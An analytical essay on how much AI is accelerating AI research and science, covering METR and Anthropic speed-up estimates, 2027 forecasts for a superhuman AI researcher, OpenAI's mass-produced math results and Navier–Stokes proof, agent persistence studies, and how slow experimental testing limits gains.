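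Anthropic is itself uncertain how much AI speeds up research. In August it wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because doubled progress is part of a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

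### From twice the pace to a date in 2027

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. If the two contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

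Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so sustaining the faster pace for several months takes perhaps 10 times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

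The AI Futures Project combined METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this figure and other recent data to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. It defines that arrival as the point when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI.

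| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, if AI can improve itself faster and faster without more chips | 2027 |
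| Keep only the full model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

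Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed a test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping only the few simulations that matched is reasonable if just the model's inputs were wrong, but if the model itself is faulty, those few may be no better than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for what went wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

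The measurement could also be wrong. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting figures like these if AI was really speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, and a 10% chance if it was not. Someone who started at 4% should then move to

0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

That is a large increase, but the outcome is still far from certain. However, 4% may have been much too low. Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace.

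### The sceptics' replies

One objection is that Anthropic's researchers may have had more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, doubling experimental computing power raises software progress by 37%, and Tadepalli calculates that it raises overall progress by 24%. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased this computing power in line with its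 researchers' productivity. The size of any increase is not public, so this is a plausible alternative explanation rather than a measurement. If Anthropic bought more chips because of AI's productivity, AI also indirectly caused part of the contribution from computing power.

The reported gains in productivity are also open to doubt. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold speed-up in labour raises software progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. Cutting experimental computing power by 91% would reduce progress by the same factor. Researchers who worked seven times as fast with AI should therefore prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing AI, and Tadepalli doubts that many would. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best AI. This implies that they work about 1.3 times as fast with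 AI.

But OpenAI's researchers compared the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so their answers understate the total effect. Greenblatt had doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

Other evidence points to a speed-up between these extremes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding tools alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

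Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models had caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although its internal models were supposedly weaker. Catching up should have been harder if AI assistance now decided who led. This is weak evidence against that view, because a company that is behind can copy what has worked elsewhere.

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, AI that surpasses experts at everything may take much longer. METR's data concern well-specified tasks, mostly with clear answers. Tadepalli argues that progress in other fields may depend on data that AI research cannot supply, which METR's assessment does not test. This objection does not affect the forecast for AI research, but it weakens the inference from that forecast to human-level AI.

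### If advances come in bursts

The acceleration may also be the result of a single discovery. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so it may simply have had the same speedup a year later.

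Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. The graph has so few models that several trends fit it. METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted.

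The explanation matters because forecasters extend the trend. If a milestone is eight years away at the old pace and progress is now twice as fast, a forecaster who extends the new trend will predict it in four years.

| What happens to the pace | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate after one more year | 7 years |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 4 years |
| It keeps doubling every year | 1.9 years |

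The present data are compatible with all three. If OpenAI's history is a guide, the pace after a burst may stay high without rising further, which implies a wait of four years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall back because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. If AI is speeding up the search and its contribution keeps growing, the shortest wait is the most realistic. Small changes in the estimated pace can quickly reverse a judgment. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Nine months later, the AI Futures Project put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario.

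If discoveries come in bursts with long waits between them, a smooth model also gives too narrow a range of outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a discovery that permanently doubles the pace. After five years, the average pace is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times the present one, the same as in a smooth model with 20% growth a year. But the pace has not changed in 33% of cases, has doubled in 41%, and has at least quadrupled in 26%. Kokotajlo has considered modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope.

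The record so far somewhat supports models that assume smooth progress. Alexander counts only two clear changes of trend in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, and thinks Cotra's assumption of steady progress has mostly been correct. But nearly all the leading companies were improving the same kind of system during the period this record covers, so it is weaker evidence about how smoothly progress would continue if they had to find a different kind.

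## What happens to arrival dates when AI systems make the attempts?

Most of the evidence on how AI affects AI research is confidential, but mathematics has a more public record. An attempt at a math problem needs little besides computing power, and a computer can often check the result. In October 2026 OpenAI also disclosed how many problems its model had tried, a number that inventors and companies rarely share.

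### One model and 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had been given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

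Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that argument. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

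The model therefore made progress on 9.3% of the problems and fully solved about 5.9%. These are success rates per problem, not per approach, because a model can try and discard many approaches in three hours. They also don't apply to open problems in general, since OpenAI chose which ones to try. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the choice of problems probably matters a great deal.

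Other projects had lower rates. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Google DeepMind twice tested its systems on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

| Project in 2026 | Problems tried | New solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
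| OpenAI, October, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |

The problems differed, so the table doesn't show how quickly the models improved. The figure of 500 is also hearsay. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it from the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog.

That uncertain number greatly affects the cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said in August that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices, or $200 each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve (Willison, 2026). If there were 490 failures and each cost as much as a success, the total would be $100,000, or $10,000 per solution, fifty times the figure that leaves out failures.

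Forecasters can't predict the results of a second try from the October rate, even with the failures included. Suppose the model had a 9.3% chance of making progress on each problem at each try. A second try at the remaining 3,628 would bring progress on about 340 more, and ten tries in all would bring progress on 62% of the original list. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the problems were within the model's reach, and that it had a 93% chance with each of those. The first try would have the same result, but the second would add only about 26 problems, and no number of tries would bring the total above 10% of the list. The truth is probably somewhere in between. In either case, a better model could make progress on problems where this one failed.

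The October release still compares well with the human record. Famous conjectures have historically had a half-life of more than a century, and at that rate mathematicians would need about ten years to settle 5.9% of a list. OpenAI's problems may have been easier on average than famous conjectures, and many had probably received less attention. But if the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole list needed only 12,000 hours of model running time, which 500 copies could complete in a day.

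### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month earlier, OpenAI had put far more effort into a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a $1 million prize has been on offer since 2000 for settling whether their solutions can break down. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that solutions can break down, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

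The search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. That is over seventy times the estimate for the whole October list, although an hour of ChatGPT Pro may not equal an agent-hour. The agents may have repeated one another's work, as rival human teams do, so the 880,000 hours are an upper limit on the amount of distinct work they did.

People dispute where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

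The answer affects what the 88 hours measure. If OpenAI's agents found the method themselves, the time includes both finding the idea that narrowed the search and doing the work that followed. If Buckmaster is right, other people had already found the promising region, and the agents only had to search within it. That later search took four years for the ammonia process and eight for the blue diode, so finishing it in 88 hours would still be remarkable. But a forecaster couldn't then assume that agents would be equally fast at a problem for which nobody had a promising method.

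On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of breakdown without any outside force. Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) describes that proof as heavily AI-assisted too. A small team working with AI could therefore make comparable progress, and 10,000 agents may not have been necessary.

### Brute search or insight?

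The October results don't look like brute search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes project. Leech and colleagues note that three hours of computing per result rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. Most of the results are proofs of general statements, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by checking one case after another.

In several cases the model connected ideas that specialists had treated separately. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. An earlier OpenAI model did something similar in May 2026 with the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which asks how often the same distance can occur among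 points on a plane. The model disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer, which mathematicians generally believed, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

Another result shows how a search can get around an obstacle. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every equation built from addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this result to fractions, they wanted a certain kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need one. A critic who judged the problem hopeless because of the missing formula would have made the mistake Gwern warns about. The proof depends on two other results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

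These examples fit both Arthur's account of invention as making links and the idea of invention as recombination. A system that has read most of mathematics can try combinations that no single specialist would think of. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says all 372 results contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand (Aaronson, 2026, in *The Mathocalypse*).

But a clever idea in a finished proof doesn't show how the model came across it. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, and the upper figure is as much text as a hundred long novels. A model could try thousands of bad ideas in that much text before it wrote down the good one. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't count the dead ends in the rest. The most striking result, a weaker form of the Riemann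 hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it needed much more than three hours.

Some work on the Erdős problems has clearly been trial and error. Liam Price, who left university before graduating, would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy of the chatbot check the answer, and repeat this until something looked workable. Price and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, solved several problems with methods like this. Whether such a search counts as insight may matter little to a forecaster, because even a very inefficient search can finish quickly when a bad idea takes almost no time or effort to try and reject.

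Some of the apparent progress on Erdős problems came from recovering lost work. In DeepMind's January project, the system found forgotten solutions to nine problems, more than twice as many as it newly solved. At Christmas 2025 Barreto announced what seemed to be the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. AI can therefore save researchers from repeating old successes, but the time a problem has been listed as open may overstate how long people have tried and failed to solve it.

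### How agents handle dead ends

Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem. They got better results when they made the problem sound easier than it was. In terms of Wu's model, the system seems to have treated the problem as hard from the start and put in too little effort to find out whether it was.

*SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in longer research projects. One researcher at IBM worked with two AI agents on two problems. In the first, they tried to build small networks in which standard programs fail to find the largest possible set of unconnected points. In the second, called Market Split, they wrote a program to find yes-or-no values that satisfy many equations at once. A "worker" agent wrote code and ran experiments, while an "ideator" agent read the literature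 and proposed directions. The researcher carried messages between them.

The worker repeatedly dropped a whole family of ideas because a few small tests had failed. The researcher challenged this and asked the ideator for new directions. The ideator proposed six approaches, including one borrowed from the design of error-correcting codes. The worker built a version of that approach and then moved on. Later the researcher asked which of the stored designs had the strongest evidence, and the worker returned to that version, which became the final design.

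When the worker again recommended giving up after small tests, the ideator took over the researcher's role and asked it to separate what it had tested from what it was concluding. One idea saved this way was to search Market Split problems from several mathematical starting points instead of one. This could help because, in a diagnostic test, the best starting point had needed about 4,000 times less searching than a typical one.

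The final program solved 18 of 33 benchmark problems that nobody had previously solved on ordinary processors. On average, a single run solved 8.6 of the 33, compared with 6.0 for a version limited to one starting point in each of its two processes. The gain is less certain across all 156 benchmark problems. The full program solved three more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 fewer to 7.2 more.

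The worker could also persist for too long. Under one early rule, it made more than five million checks from a single starting point without success. It then switched to dividing its effort evenly, which is similar to the best strategy in Wu's model.

Many of the worker's rejections were correct. For example, it dropped one of the ideator's designs after a standard program solved the resulting problems in under seven seconds. Verma and colleagues studied only two projects with one researcher, chose which episodes to analyse, and make no causal claim. They also cite a study of two agent systems, which found that the agents rarely returned to approaches they had set aside, although in Wu's model going back is sometimes the best policy.

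In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models large, cluttered images and asked about tiny details, which the models could inspect with a zoom tool. Giving up or answering too early accounted for 75% of one model's failures and 85% of the other's.

Standard reinforcement learning helped little on the hardest questions, because a model that never finds the answer gets no reward to learn from. So during training, Sarch and colleagues deleted each wrong answer, kept the record of where the model had already looked, and made it zoom in somewhere else. The first model's accuracy on hard questions rose to 66%, compared with 50% after standard training. It also did better than a model trained with extra attempts that each started from scratch, which suggests that keeping the record of failed attempts helped.

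Persistence is safer in that test than in research, because every image contained the answer. A research agent trained never to give up could spend its whole budget on a dead end. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading models, which may behave differently.

Early stopping reduces the benefit of faster exploration. An agent that tests ten times as many approaches as a human team, but wrongly drops four out of five sound ones, finds sound approaches only twice as fast as a team that drops no sound ones. Its failures would also be weak evidence that the approaches it dropped are dead ends.

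### When the test is slow

Scientists in many fields can't test their ideas on a computer. "AI in Science: Early Insights" (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

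These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in laboratory funding. But a growing backlog is also what we would expect if AI produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them. In that case the exploration rate would hardly change, because untested ideas don't count as approaches tried.

A simple calculation shows how much slow tests limit the gain. Suppose testing takes up 80% of a research cycle, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The other 20% shrinks to 2%, so the cycle takes 82% as long as before, and research goes 1/0.82 ≈ 1.22 times as fast. In general, if testing takes a share *s* of the time and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up is

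1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

| Share of the cycle spent on tests | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest takes no time | Rest is 10 times faster and tests are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 7.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 2.1 times |

When tests take up 80% of the time, even an AI that did all the other work instantly would raise the overall speedup only from 1.22 to 1.25. Making the tests twice as fast would help far more.

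AI can also help by choosing better tests. If testing takes 80% of the two years per batch in the original worked example, AI that speeds up the rest of the work tenfold cuts the expected wait from 10.8 years to 8.8. If it also rules out enough dead ends in advance to raise the share of sound approaches from 5% to 10%, the wait falls to 4.8 years. The chemists who used machine learning to pick 23 catalysts out of 8,191 were trying to avoid dead ends in this way.

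The calculation assumes that laboratories keep running the same number of tests at once. With more money, they could run more in parallel, which would shorten the search but not any single test, such as a trial that has to follow patients for eight years.

Mathematics also slows down when people have to check the results. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the Erdős problems, complains of AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Lean removes much of this bottleneck for proofs, but most other fields have nothing like it.

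### Which base rates still hold

A base rate from the human era combines how many attempts a goal needs with how many attempts people make in a year. AI can change the number of attempts per year enormously within months. In January 2026, a forecaster using the historical record of conjectures would have given the Navier–Stokes problem and Erdős's unit distance conjecture about a 0.6% chance each of being settled that year. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Picking out two successes exaggerates how far off the old rate was, but the hundreds of other results in the October release also suggest it was too low.

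For an open conjecture, the number of new models released may now be a better predictor of a solution than the number of years passed. Suppose each new leading model solves 5% of the problems that its predecessors left open, and one appears every four months. Models would then solve about 14% of the remaining problems each year, and half of the original set in four and a half years. Neither input is well established. The remaining problems get harder as the easier ones are solved, while the models get better, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger. October 2026 alone is a poor basis for extrapolation, because a model's first pass through a long list of problems yields all the easy successes at once.

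The record of human attempts remains more useful where tests are slow. Suppose a type of technology has historically taken 40 years on average, and AI makes everything except testing ten times faster. The average falls only to about 33 years if tests took up 80% of that time, but to less than eight if they took up 10%.

Many technologies need both design work and physical work. AI could quickly design a fusion reactor, but someone would still have to build and run it. A forecaster should therefore divide the historical development time into stages and shorten only those that AI can speed up. Which stages those are may change, since a good enough simulation can replace a slow physical test with a fast calculation, much as the Wrights used a wind tunnel in place of full-size gliders.
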